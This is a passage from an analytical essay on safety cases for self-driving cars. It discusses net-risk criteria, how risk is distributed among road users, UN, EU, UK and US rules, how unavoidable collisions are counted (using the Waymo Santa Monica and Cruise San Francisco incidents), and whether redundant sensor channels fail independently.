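| No transfer of risk to vulnerable groups | Reject | Pedestrians are worse off |

The fleet fails BMW's criterion only because total deaths have not fallen far enough. If deaths in cars fell to 15, the total would be 45 and the fleet would pass, even with pedestrian deaths still at 30. Under minimum endogenous mortality, the outcome depends on how concentrated the extra risk is. Each pedestrian's risk of dying that year rises by one in a million if 10 million pedestrians share the extra risk, but by one in 10,000 if only 100,000 share it.

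ALARP does not specifically protect pedestrians, since leaving out a reasonable safety measure for occupants would count against the fleet just as much.

The best argument for releasing these cars is that more people will die if we wait. Each year of delay means 40 more deaths in cars and 10 fewer among pedestrians, or 30 more deaths in total. Koopman and Widen trace this kind of reasoning to a 2017 RAND report, which popularized the idea that self-driving cars should be released once they are 10% safer than human drivers. They reply with Goodall's remark that a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants and 100 more pedestrians may be unacceptable despite saving 900 lives. The pedestrians did not agree to take on more risk for the occupants' sake.

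That answer still leaves the 30 deaths. However, the company usually has options between releasing the car everywhere and not releasing it at all. It could start on motorways, where there are hardly any pedestrians, or allow city driving only by day. If 25 of the 40 lives saved in cars are saved on motorways, a motorway-only release saves those 25 without exposing city pedestrians to the faulty detection. A manufacturer who wants to justify the extra pedestrian deaths should have to show that no such restriction would work.

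### Germany's rules for unavoidable accidents

In 2017, a German government ethics commission tried to combine a net comparison with limits on how a car may treat individuals. As Koopman and Widen summarize its rules, the authorities should license an automated system only if it promises a positive risk balance, in which case the remaining risks can be acceptable. The invented fleet meets this condition.

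The commission's rules for unavoidable accidents would not prevent this transfer of risk either, because they cover what a car decides in a single crash. The hypothetical cars hit pedestrians because they detect them too late, not because they choose to hit them to save an occupant. Koopman and Widen therefore treat intentional transfers of risk separately from statistical ones, and a safety case needs evidence about both.

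One of the rules puts people before property and animals. Engineers can test this by simulating emergencies and checking that the car never accepts a higher risk of injury to avoid damaging an object. Applied strictly, though, the rule would make the car wreck a parked van to reduce someone's chance of a bruise by one in a billion. To avoid such results, developers would have to decide which risks are too small to count, because the rule sets no threshold.

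The commission also ruled out selecting victims by personal features such as age or sex. Engineers can test for this by running the same simulated emergency twice and changing only the person's age. If both people would move in the same way and have the same chance of injury, the car should choose the same path.

Deciding what the car may do is harder when the injury risk differs between people. Waymo's test, for example, uses a stricter injury threshold for child pedestrians than for adults. A car that recognizes a child can allow for sudden movements and slow down earlier. Using age this way protects the child without treating anyone's life as worth more. But if the car must hit either a child or an adult, and it hits the adult because the child would suffer worse injuries, age has indirectly influenced who gets hurt. Engineers cannot settle with a test whether that counts as selection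 by a personal feature.

The commission's position on the number of people harmed is less clear. It rejected offsetting one life against another, and it did not want people who gain nothing from the automated car to be sacrificed for those inside it. Yet it accepted that reducing the number of innocent people harmed might sometimes be justifiable. Suppose a car would hit two pedestrians in the road if it braked, or one person on the pavement if it swerved, and each person hit would have a 50% chance of serious injury. Swerving halves the expected number of serious injuries, from 1 to 0.5, but it endangers someone who was safe.

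One defence of a general policy of reducing injuries is that nobody knows in advance whether they will be in the road or on the pavement. If everyone is twice as likely to be one of the two people in the road as the one on the pavement, the policy reduces everyone's risk. The defence is weaker for a street vendor who stands on the pavement all day, because the policy mostly adds to his risk. A developer can test whether the car reduces expected injuries, but someone still has to decide whether the vendor has a right to object.

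Koopman and Widen suggest a simpler rule until people agree on something better. Once the car estimates that it is reasonably likely to harm someone, it may still brake or try to avoid the harm, but it may not endanger anyone who was not already at risk. For example, it could not swerve away from a tree and run over a pedestrian, even to save several occupants. They admit that this rule may not minimize total harm. They expect such dilemmas to make up a small share of crashes, since a car that often gets into them has more serious problems.

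Engineers can check this rule by simulating thousands of unavoidable collisions and counting how often the car hits someone who was not in its original path. But the rule does not specify what probability of hitting someone in the new path is acceptable. In the earlier brake-or-swerve example, a lane that looked clear had an 8% chance of holding someone. If the rule forbids any chance of harm to an additional person, the car can almost never swerve. Otherwise the developer has to choose a limit.

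### What the law requires

The UN's vehicle forum voted for its regulation on automated driving on 24 June 2026. The text requires the car to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", as quoted in the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), and adds several duties. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the duties in the draft of January 2026. The car's driving must not cause a collision, and the car must aim to reduce the severity of any unavoidable collision. The draft set no quantitative performance requirements. UN Regulation 157 for lane-keeping systems limits the duty not to cause collisions to those that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

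A proposed amendment to the guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let each manufacturer explain how it applies the comparison, and no method would be presumed better. Two companies could therefore use different versions of the careful driver. One could compare total injuries, while the other could compare pedestrian injuries separately. The invented fleet might pass the first comparison but fail the second.

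The regulation is not yet in force. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), the forum adopted identical rules under two treaties. The 1958 Agreement has 62 parties and lets a car approved in one country go on sale in the others without further checks. The United Nations (2026) announced on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted under this agreement unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. Thirteen objections would stop it. China, the United States and Canada voted for the rules under the 1998 Agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition and lets each country decide how to use them.

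The original text of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, defined unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026. The original definition compares overall risk, and on the most natural reading the invented fleet passes this test. A 2020 expert report for the Commission went further, recommending that no category of road user should face more harm even if total harm falls.

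Britain's draft safety principles of June 2026 come closest to that recommendation. They again use careful and competent human drivers as the standard, which the government considers a higher bar than the average driver. Principle 6 adds a duty about how risk is distributed, which includes "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The draft does not define "disproportionate". A 50% rise in risk for pedestrians would be hard to defend, but a 5% rise alongside a large benefit for occupants might pass. The accompanying explanation sounds stricter, since it opposes improving overall safety at the expense of any group. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the UK government's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026).

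The UK government considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to show whether a car meets such a target, collision rates vary between types of road, and some police forces have had problems with their data. Collision figures also become available only after the cars are in use, but the minister has to decide before then. These are good reasons not to make a crash rate the only entry test, but they do not rule out a numerical limit that officials check later. The government already has to report on the fleet's safety every year.

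California's rules of April 2026 require developers to set out their argument in a safety case. As of March, according to Sidley's analysis, no federal regulation specifically covered automated driving systems. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* asked for comments on the draft UN rules, including how they could relate to future US action. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February, would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority. US vehicle standards must by law be specific and objective, which makes it difficult to adopt a general duty to drive like a careful person. For now, NHTSA can act against an unreasonable risk through recalls, which enforce a duty without setting an overall numerical limit on risk.

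### When engineers can stop

Engineers have a practical objection to duties without numbers. Suppose a team reduces missed pedestrians from 1 in 1,000 encounters to 1 in 10,000. The car still misses some, and the team cannot tell from a duty to protect pedestrians whether to release it or keep working. BMW's method answers that question for the partly blocked lane with a target of one failure in two million encounters. Without such a target, the decision may depend on how badly the company needs the product, or the team may keep improving a car that could already be saving lives.

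But a net-risk criterion also requires someone to choose how much safer than human drivers the cars must be. Koopman and Widen cite figures from 10% safer, in the RAND report, to a hundred times safer, which a study of public attitudes found would be broadly acceptable. The same study found that four to five times safer might be tolerable. In a region with 100 deaths a year, 10% safer would allow 90 deaths, four to five times safer would allow 20 to 25, and a hundred times safer would allow 1.

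The duty not to shift risk can also be expressed as numerical limits. In the invented region, the limits could be 80 deaths in cars and 20 among pedestrians, alongside a limit on the total. If the cars drive more slowly after dark and deaths change to 42 in cars and 19 among pedestrians, both group limits are met and the total falls to 61. The engineers can then defend stopping there.

Limits for separate groups need more data than a limit on the total. If the true risk to pedestrians had not changed, chance alone would produce a split of 20 and 30 deaths, or a more unequal one in the same direction, about one time in ten. Serious injuries would give clearer evidence. If they are ten times as common and rise from 200 to 300, chance is a very unlikely explanation. But they may not follow deaths exactly, since a car that fails only at high speed can cause many more deaths and few more injuries.

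Checking many groups also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a regulator checks ten groups whose true risk has not changed, using a test that gives a false alarm one time in ten. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 65%. A rule that no group may ever have a worse year would therefore reject many safe fleets. Regulators should name the groups before they see the data and state how large an increase in risk they will tolerate. The British draft would be much easier to apply if it defined "disproportionate" in this way.

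Negligence is harder to express as a rate, but examiners already judge careful driving without one. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering holding lane-keeping systems to the standard of a driver skilled enough to start training as a driving examiner. British agencies have adapted the framework their own driving examiners use to automated vehicles. An examiner can notice bad habits, such as following too closely or rolling through stop signs, and decide whether the car passes. But the car would meet BMW's partly blocked lane only about twice in 100 hours of such driving, so developers still need a numerical target for rare emergencies.

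## Which collisions are unavoidable and who is charged with them

A numerical target for rare emergencies only works if everyone counts the same collisions. When a pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the carmaker may say that no driver could have avoided the collision and leave it out of the car's record. A critic may reply that the car was going too fast for the street. They can both be right, because the carmaker considers only what the car could do once the pedestrian stepped out, while the critic also considers how fast it was going before that.

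### When the clock starts

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 14 metres ahead of a car, with no room to steer around them. The car starts braking after 0.3 seconds and slows at 7 m/s². It hits the pedestrian at about 27 km/h if it was travelling at 50 km/h, but stops in about 12 metres if it was travelling at 40 km/h. It can stop in time from any speed up to about 43 km/h.

The collision at 50 km/h is unavoidable if the analysis starts when the pedestrian appears. Starting the analysis two seconds earlier makes it avoidable, because the car can then slow to 40 km/h in 1.4 seconds by braking gently at 2 m/s².

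Every collision is avoidable if the car's driving is judged from an early enough moment, because the car could have stayed in the garage. A sensible starting moment is when a careful driver would have had a reason to slow down, such as a row of vans hiding the pavement or a school at drop-off time. On an open road with nobody in sight, there may be no reason until the danger itself appears.

Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos, in *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment*, warn developers against testing only critical situations, because a situation that is ordinary for one system can be critical for one that performs worse. For example, a car travelling at 40 km/h has to brake hard for the pedestrian 14 metres ahead but avoids a collision, so an engineer who collects only collisions will never examine its approach speed.

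### Leaving collisions out of the count

Werling and colleagues leave out collisions that other road users cause through misconduct and that the automated system cannot prevent. This is reasonable because such collisions are weak evidence of how well the car drives, but it makes a comparison with human drivers misleading if the record for human drivers still includes them.

In BMW's example, human driving leads to 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of these come from collisions that someone else caused and the driver could not have prevented. An automated car that drives exactly as well as people would also have 60 such injuries and 90 others per billion hours.

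| Treatment of the 60 injuries | Automated car | Human drivers | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out for the car only | 90 | 150 | Car 40% safer |
| Left out for both | 90 | 90 | Equal |
| Counted for both | 150 | 150 | Equal |

BMW's safety factor of 2 does not correct the mismatch. The car must have fewer than 75 counted injuries when compared with the full human figure, but fewer than 45 when compared with the matching figure. A car with 70 would pass the mismatched test, although it has only 22% fewer injuries than human drivers in collisions that a driver can prevent.

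The published example seems to contain this mismatch. It takes the human rate from public accident statistics, and Werling and colleagues do not mention removing the same kind of collision from them. The numbers are illustrative, and BMW may have counted the same kinds of collision for humans and cars in the real product. Still, a developer who copied the example would make a car look safer than it is.

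Counting all injuries for both the car and human drivers is fair but makes a safety factor very hard to meet. If the car cannot prevent 60 injuries, it must cause fewer than 15 others to stay below the limit of 75. Excluding unpreventable injuries for both tests the car's driving more directly. However, someone then has to judge which human crashes the driver could have prevented, and a police report is better evidence of who broke a rule than of whether the other driver could have stopped.

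Another problem is that "cannot prevent" in BMW's definition refers to the automated system itself. Taken literally, this lets the maker of a worse car exclude more collisions. If the car in the 14-metre example took a full second to react, it would hit the pedestrian at 33 km/h from a starting speed of 40 km/h. Its maker could exclude this collision because the car could not prevent it, even though a car that reacted in 0.3 seconds would have stopped in time. The standard for what is preventable therefore must not depend on the abilities of the car being assessed.

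BMW's engineers applied the exclusion more narrowly in the case of the partly blocked lane. They counted the crashes that followed a late alarm, even though another driver had created the obstruction. If they had excluded those crashes, they would have had much less reason to cap the car's speed.

### Comparing the car with a driver in the same conflict

Waymo ignores fault when it compares its crash record with that of human drivers, so nobody has to decide which crashes were unavoidable. Of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, 88 were rear-end crashes, and in many of those the other driver probably failed to stop. If Waymo removed all 88 from its own record but left the human figure unchanged, its reduction in injury crashes would rise from 82% to 91%.

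According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo's collision avoidance test scores a scenario as neutral when the automated driving system and the benchmark driver do equally well. A collision that neither could avoid therefore has no effect on the score if it is equally severe for both. This rule is better than BMW's exclusion because it uses the benchmark driver, rather than the car's own ability, to determine which collisions count as preventable.

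But the test does not assess the car's approach speed, because NIEON, Waymo's attentive benchmark driver, starts at the same speed as the car. In the 14-metre example, NIEON also hits the pedestrian when it starts at 50 km/h, and a car that reacts sooner may even score better than NIEON on severity. Waymo's predicted collision rate does reflect approach speed, since a car that often drives too fast past parked vans will have more collisions, but it can't be used to separate collisions caused by the approach from those caused by a slow reaction.

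### What a competent driver could have prevented

A manufacturer applying UN Regulation 157's test of "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collisions needs one kind of evidence to judge whether a collision is foreseeable and another to judge whether it is preventable.

Op den Camp and colleagues link "foreseeable" to how often a scenario occurs. In more than 110,000 km of European motorway driving, they found 6,316 cases of another vehicle cutting in, or about one every 17 km, so cut-ins are clearly foreseeable. Cut-ins that leave almost no gap are rarer, and they do not say how rare a scenario must be before it stops being foreseeable. Whether a scenario is foreseeable also depends on where and when its frequency is measured. A child running into the road may be rare per kilometre of city driving as a whole but fairly common per kilometre outside a school when pupils are arriving.

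A collision usually counts as "preventable" if a well-trained, capable and attentive human driver could have prevented it in the same situation. The regulation's guidance specifies this driver's reactions numerically. For a cut-in, timing starts when the other car has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognize the danger and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

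These values can be used to calculate which collisions count as preventable. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other car cuts in at 40 km/h. The model driver avoids the collision if the gap is at least about 10 metres when timing starts. With a smaller gap, the collision does not count as preventable. The automated car from the earlier example, which reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², needs a gap of only about 4 metres to avoid the collision.

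At a gap of 6 metres, then, the automated car can avoid a collision that the model driver cannot. It must do so, because the regulation also requires the car to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. The model driver's performance is a minimum that slower systems must still meet. BMW's exclusion, read literally, sets no such minimum.

In 2022 the UN added another model, which brakes gently as soon as the gap becomes uncomfortable and can therefore avoid some collisions that the older model cannot. But both models react only to a vehicle that is already visible, and neither slows down in case someone steps out. This limitation hardly matters for Regulation 157, which covers roads closed to pedestrians, but it is the main concern for a self-driving taxi outside a school.

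### A child near a school in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video from the school and the car. (The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers.)

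The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into a side street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, moved to its front and ran across the road, behind a large SUV. The car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a school zone with a 25 mph limit. About 40 feet (12 metres) before the crash site, the limit had been 15 mph.

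According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, so if the model is right, the faster reaction spared her a much harder impact. If both the car and the human driver braked at 7 m/s², the car would have started braking about 0.3 seconds sooner.

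However, both the car and the model driver start at 17 mph. Under constant braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph therefore takes as much distance as stopping from about 16 mph (17² − 6² = 253, and √253 ≈ 15.9). If the girl had appeared at the same distance ahead, the Waymo would have stopped in time from 15 mph, the limit that had applied until less than two seconds earlier. The margin is small, though, and the reported speeds are approximate.

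An attentive human would have had to approach even more slowly. If the Waymo reacted in 0.3 seconds and braked at 7 m/s², the human in Waymo's comparison reacted in about 0.6 seconds and could have stopped only from about 13 mph or less. Whether the collision was preventable therefore depends on how fast a careful driver would have passed a queue of cars outside a school, which Waymo's comparison does not address. Most drivers on that street may go faster than 17 mph, in which case the car drove more cautiously than they do, though perhaps still not cautiously enough.

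| Rule | How it would treat this collision |
|---|---|
| BMW's exclusion | Leave it out, if a child's dash is misconduct and the clock starts when she appears |
| Waymo's avoidance test | A tie on collisions, with a possible gain on severity |
| Waymo's crash record | Count it as an injury crash |
| Regulation 157's test, if applied to city streets | Foreseeable; preventable if a competent driver would have approached at about 13 mph or less |

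Federal investigators are examining the car's conduct from an earlier point than Waymo did. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. According to its *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the time of day and the children in the area. It also planned to examine how Waymo's cars are meant to behave in and around school zones, including whether they keep to the speed limits. As of its 3 March account, the NTSB had not determined the probable cause.

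NHTSA wrote that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB later described the SUV as waiting in a queue at a stop sign. This difference could matter. Passengers may get out of a car in either case, but a queue outside a school at drop-off time is a particularly clear sign that children may do so, and the Waymo had made a drop-off there itself.

NHTSA later asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones, how they recognize children and groups of children, and how often each car had driven through a school zone. It also asked for any simulations of the incident. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply, so outsiders cannot check how Waymo arrived at 14 mph or whether it also tried lower approach speeds.

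### After the first impact in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at around 7 mph, which added to her serious injuries.

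In a recall report to NHTSA that November, Cruise explained that its collision detection software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car therefore tried to move out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software.

The human driver started the conflict, and the Cruise car had very little time to react once the woman landed in front of it. Under BMW's rule, the Cruise car's first impact might well not be counted. Even in this case, the result depends on when the analysis starts, because she was in the road ahead of both cars before either hit her, and a careful driver might have waited until she was clear.

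The dragging is much easier to judge, because the car was standing still and could have prevented all further harm by staying there. An accounting rule that treats the whole event as one collision, and excuses the car because someone else started it, would also excuse the car's decision to move again. The car therefore has to be assessed again each time it has a new choice.

A safety case therefore also needs hazard scenarios for the time after a collision. BMW's simulation of the blocked lane covers only injuries from the impact, so engineers would have to add the harm from driving off afterwards as a separate scenario with its own limit on failures.

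Pulling over after a collision is often sensible, because another vehicle may hit a car that stays in a traffic lane. Suppose staying in the lane leads to one serious injury in every 1,000 stops, while pulling over with someone trapped under the car always causes one. Pulling over then does less harm only if the chance that someone is trapped is below 1 in 1,000. The car may be able to establish that after a minor collision with a truck, but not after hitting a pedestrian whose position it no longer knows. In that case, it should wait for a person to check.

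The Waymo in Santa Monica stayed in its lane after the impact. According to the NTSB, a remote assistance agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. NHTSA is examining how the car approached the collision and how it responded afterwards.

### A shared starting moment and reference driver

Developers and regulators could settle much of this dispute by agreeing on a published rule that defines the reference driver and the moment from which that driver's reaction time is counted. The guidance to Regulation 157 already defines both for motorway cut-ins. No comparable rule exists for a child who runs out from a queue of cars. The 2026 UN regulation sets a general standard of a competent and careful driver but does not specify the numbers for this case.

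The reference driver would have to choose an approach speed rather than use the automated car's. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* describes a method that could help to find that speed. Expert assessors judge how well people drive, and researchers use these judgements to work out the range within which a competent driver stays. So far they have tried this only for following distances on motorways. The paper calls which collisions a competent driver can prevent an important research topic, and predicts that covering many scenarios and driving cultures will take far more work.

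Until such ranges exist, a developer could run the benchmark driver at several approach speeds and publish all the results. For Santa Monica, Waymo could add the outcomes at 15 and 12 mph to the one it has already given for 17 mph. Readers could then see how much the result depends on the approach speed, and Waymo would not have to concede that the lower speeds were right.

The same rule must apply to human crashes, or the comparison will be as lopsided as in BMW's example. Companies should also keep publishing the total with no crashes excluded, since nobody can improve that figure by redefining "unavoidable". The reference speed needs to be public before a crash happens, because a company that chooses it afterwards will know whether its choice counts the crash against the car. The Santa Monica collision, for example, counts against the car if assessors decide that a careful driver passes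 a school queue at 12 mph, but not if they decide on 17 mph.

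## Whether failures are independent

BMW's calculation depends on its three sensor channels failing independently, meaning that a miss by one channel does not make a miss by another more likely. With this assumption, engineers can support a failure probability as low as 5 × 10⁻⁷, the target for the partly blocked lane, with thousands of tests instead of millions. But thousands of tests are too few to show that the assumption is true.

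### How the vote reduces the testing

In the pedestrian example from Werling and colleagues, the sensors' 0, 1 and 2 misses in 1,000 encounters give failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The car fails to brake when at least two sensors miss the same person. If the misses are independent, the probability of this is:

vote failure = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

Each of the first three terms is the chance that both sensors in a particular pair miss the person. The last term corrects for counting three times, instead of once, any encounter that all three sensors miss. The result is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Engineers who tested only the finished car would need about 91,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, so independence cuts the testing by a factor of about 100.

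The 1,000 encounters also provide direct but much weaker evidence about the vote. If the second sensor's only miss fell in the same encounter as one of the third sensor's two misses, the vote failed once and its estimated failure probability is 2/1002. If the misses fell in different encounters, the vote never failed and the estimate is 1/1002. Even the lower estimate is about 90 times as high as 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

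Finding no overlap would also be weak evidence of independence. The second sensor missed only one person, so there was only one chance to see both it and the third sensor fail. Even if the third sensor shared half of the second sensor's misses, engineers would have a 50% chance of seeing no overlap.

Three equally good channels meet the target of 5 × 10⁻⁷ if each fails in no more than 4.1 out of 10,000 encounters. Supporting that figure takes about 2,450 trials without a failure, compared with two million to test the vote as a whole.

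### A small shared fraction is enough to miss the target

Some of each channel's failures may have a common cause, meaning that one condition makes all three channels fail together. If 0.12% of each channel's failures are of this kind, or about one in 800, they alone account for all the failures the target allows. Reliability engineers call this a beta-factor model, where beta is the shared fraction.

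| Failures shared by all three channels | Vote failure if each channel fails 4.1 times in 10,000 | Clean trials per channel needed to meet the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,450 |
| 0.12% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 4,000 |
| 1% | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 20,000 |
| 10% | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 200,000 |

The last column shows that imperfect redundancy is still valuable. Even with 10% of failures shared, engineers need only a tenth of the two million trials. But they have to know the shared fraction, and Werling and colleagues point out that it is hard to estimate from rare failures. Engineers could expect to see one shared failure in 800 failures of a channel. At 4.1 failures in 10,000 encounters, a channel needs about two million encounters to fail that often, which is the amount of testing the vote was meant to avoid.

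Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, reach the same conclusion with correlation, a measure that is 0 for independent failures and 1 for failures that always coincide. For two channels that each fail with probability p, and a correlation of ρ between their failures, the chance that both fail is approximately:

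joint failure = ρ × p + p²

The second term is the result for independent channels. To keep the full benefit, ρ has to be about as small as p. A correlation of 0.01, which most researchers would call negligible, limits the benefit to a factor of about 100, however reliable the channels are. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving a low enough correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

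The reduction in testing therefore comes from an engineering argument that the channels have little in common, and test data cannot replace that argument. The argument may still be good, but engineers have to make it separately for each possible cause of shared failure.

### Conditions that affect several sensors

Bad weather can make channels fail together even if their failures are independent in any given weather. Suppose 1% of encounters happen in fog, and each channel misses 2 obstacles in 10,000 in clear air and 2 in 100 in fog. Each channel's average miss rate is then about 4 in 10,000, just within the limit. But the vote fails in 1.2 of every 100,000 encounters, 24 times the target, and nearly all of these failures happen in fog. A test of 2,450 representative encounters would include about 25 in fog, and a given channel would more likely than not detect the obstacle in all 25.

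The most effective remedy is to keep the system out of fog. In this example, that reduces the vote's failure probability to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. BMW's system did not operate in rain, and Werling and colleagues assume that the car detects extreme weather and either hands over to the driver or stops. The safety case must then cover the weather detector, because it has to recognize the fog before the car meets an obstacle in it.

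Rain can also affect the sensors and the brakes together. For example, a car travelling at 60 km/h might start braking 0.3 seconds after it detects an obstacle. In dry weather it detects the obstacle from 30 metres away and can stop in 25 metres. In rain it detects the obstacle from 26 metres away but needs 28 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 18 km/h. Neither effect alone would have caused the crash. If it rains in 10% of encounters and engineers treat the two effects as independent, they calculate that both occur in 1% of encounters. Both actually occur in 10%, so the calculation understates the danger by a factor of ten.

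Two sensors can miss the same stationary object even in good weather. Radar software often gives little weight to echoes from things that do not move, because bridges, signs and manhole covers constantly produce such echoes. If the lidar software also relies on movement to tell real obstacles from clutter, both may miss a car that has stopped between two lanes. The camera may detect the stopped car clearly, but the self-driving car does not brake because the vote requires two sensors to detect an obstacle.

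The channels in BMW's example also share some inputs. Each uses the car's measured speed to determine when an obstacle is too close. If the car is travelling at 60 km/h but its measured speed is 50 km/h, none of the three channels reacts until the obstacle is about 18 metres away, although the car needs 25 metres to stop. The car then hits the obstacle at about 35 km/h, even though all three sensors detected it correctly.

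For simplicity, Werling and colleagues leave errors in the measured speed and estimated lane position out of the example. But their lane-keeping estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour suggests that errors in lane position could matter. If each such failure lasts 10 seconds and makes the car place the obstacle outside its lane, the chance that one is under way when the car meets a blocked lane is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, nearly three times the target for the whole system. The true rate may be far lower because lane estimation uses both the camera and a map, but the 2,000 hours without a failure behind the estimate are too few to show that.

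Faults can also get into the data before the software combines or compares it. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists frozen images, delayed data and wrong calibration among the faults that can defeat redundancy. A sensor with a calibration fault may appear healthy while reporting every object in the wrong place. If a knock bends a bracket that holds two sensors, both may report the stopped car half a metre to one side, outside the lane.

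### Different sensors

Developers mainly rely on sensors that work in different ways. Mobileye's *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, argues for this approach. It estimates that direct validation would mean recording the driving of 3.3 million cars for a year, and proposes combining separately tested sensing systems instead. Cameras have trouble in bad weather and metal objects can confuse radar, but neither problem affects the other sensor.

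Camera and lidar are a harder case because fog, heavy rain and snow affect both. Mobileye argues that they make different mistakes. The camera may miss a real object, while the lidar may report a "ghost", an object that does not exist, because particles in the air reflect its light. The argument holds only if the two sensors' misses are independent of each other and their ghosts are independent of each other. Mobileye calls this one-sided independence, which is weaker than full independence and therefore more plausible. But dense fog can also weaken the lidar's signal from a real pedestrian, so that both sensors miss the same person.

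*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) criticizes the usual practice of merging camera, radar and lidar data into one picture. The sensors' fields of view overlap, but the car depends on a single combined result. The paper recommends two separate sensing systems, each good enough for the car to drive safely without the other, so that mud on a camera lens does not disable both.

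A car with two separate systems could brake whenever either one detects an obstacle. If each system missed 4.1 obstacles in 10,000, both would miss 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ of obstacles, a third of the share that BMW's three-channel vote misses. However, any false detection by either system would make the car brake for nothing. BMW requires two votes so that a single false detection cannot cause emergency braking. The choice between the designs therefore depends on the number of misses, how often each sensor makes false detections, and how dangerous false braking is.

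### Separate training and separate programmers

BMW's channels use neural networks, which learn to detect objects from labelled examples. If all three networks learned from the same examples, they might all fail to recognize the same unusual vehicle. Werling and colleagues therefore train them on separate data and check the training tools for errors. Separate data help less if the same people label each set, because they may repeat the same mistake, such as leaving out half-hidden pedestrians.

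Gottschalk and colleagues tested how much training two networks on separate data reduces the correlation between their errors, using networks that recognize handwritten letters and small photographs. For letters, the correlation was 0.71 when both networks trained on the same examples and 0.58 when they trained on separate ones. For photographs, it fell from about 0.73 to 0.65. Changing the design of one network or the way its training started made almost no difference.

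For the letters, each network was wrong about 10% of the time. Independent networks would both have been wrong on about 1.1% of letters, but at a correlation of 0.58 the figure is about 6.5%. Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks not to make the same mistakes. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. In another test, they simulated different sensors by showing the networks up to five views of a three-dimensional digit. This lowered the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to provide the full saving.

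The results show that developers cannot assume networks fail independently just because they had separate training data. They do not give a correlation for BMW's car, because these were simple networks with high error rates and because two views of a digit differ much less than a camera image differs from a radar echo.

Ordinary software has the same problem. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 programs to one specification, and ran each program on a million inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, but on 1,255 inputs at least two failed together, far more than would be expected if their failures were independent. Some inputs were harder than others, and different students made mistakes on the same ones. Several versions can still be more reliable than one, but multiplying their failure rates overstates the benefit.

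### Measured joint misses on the road

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, provide more direct evidence. They ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the same recorded drives and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. Their counts imply these rates:

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
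|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

Both detectors miss distant objects more often, which by itself makes their misses coincide. Even within each distance band, though, they miss more objects together than they would if their failures were independent. The two sensors still complement each other. Under 10 metres, the camera found two thirds of the objects that the lidar missed. It was especially useful for small objects such as traffic cones, which reflect few of the lidar's laser pulses.

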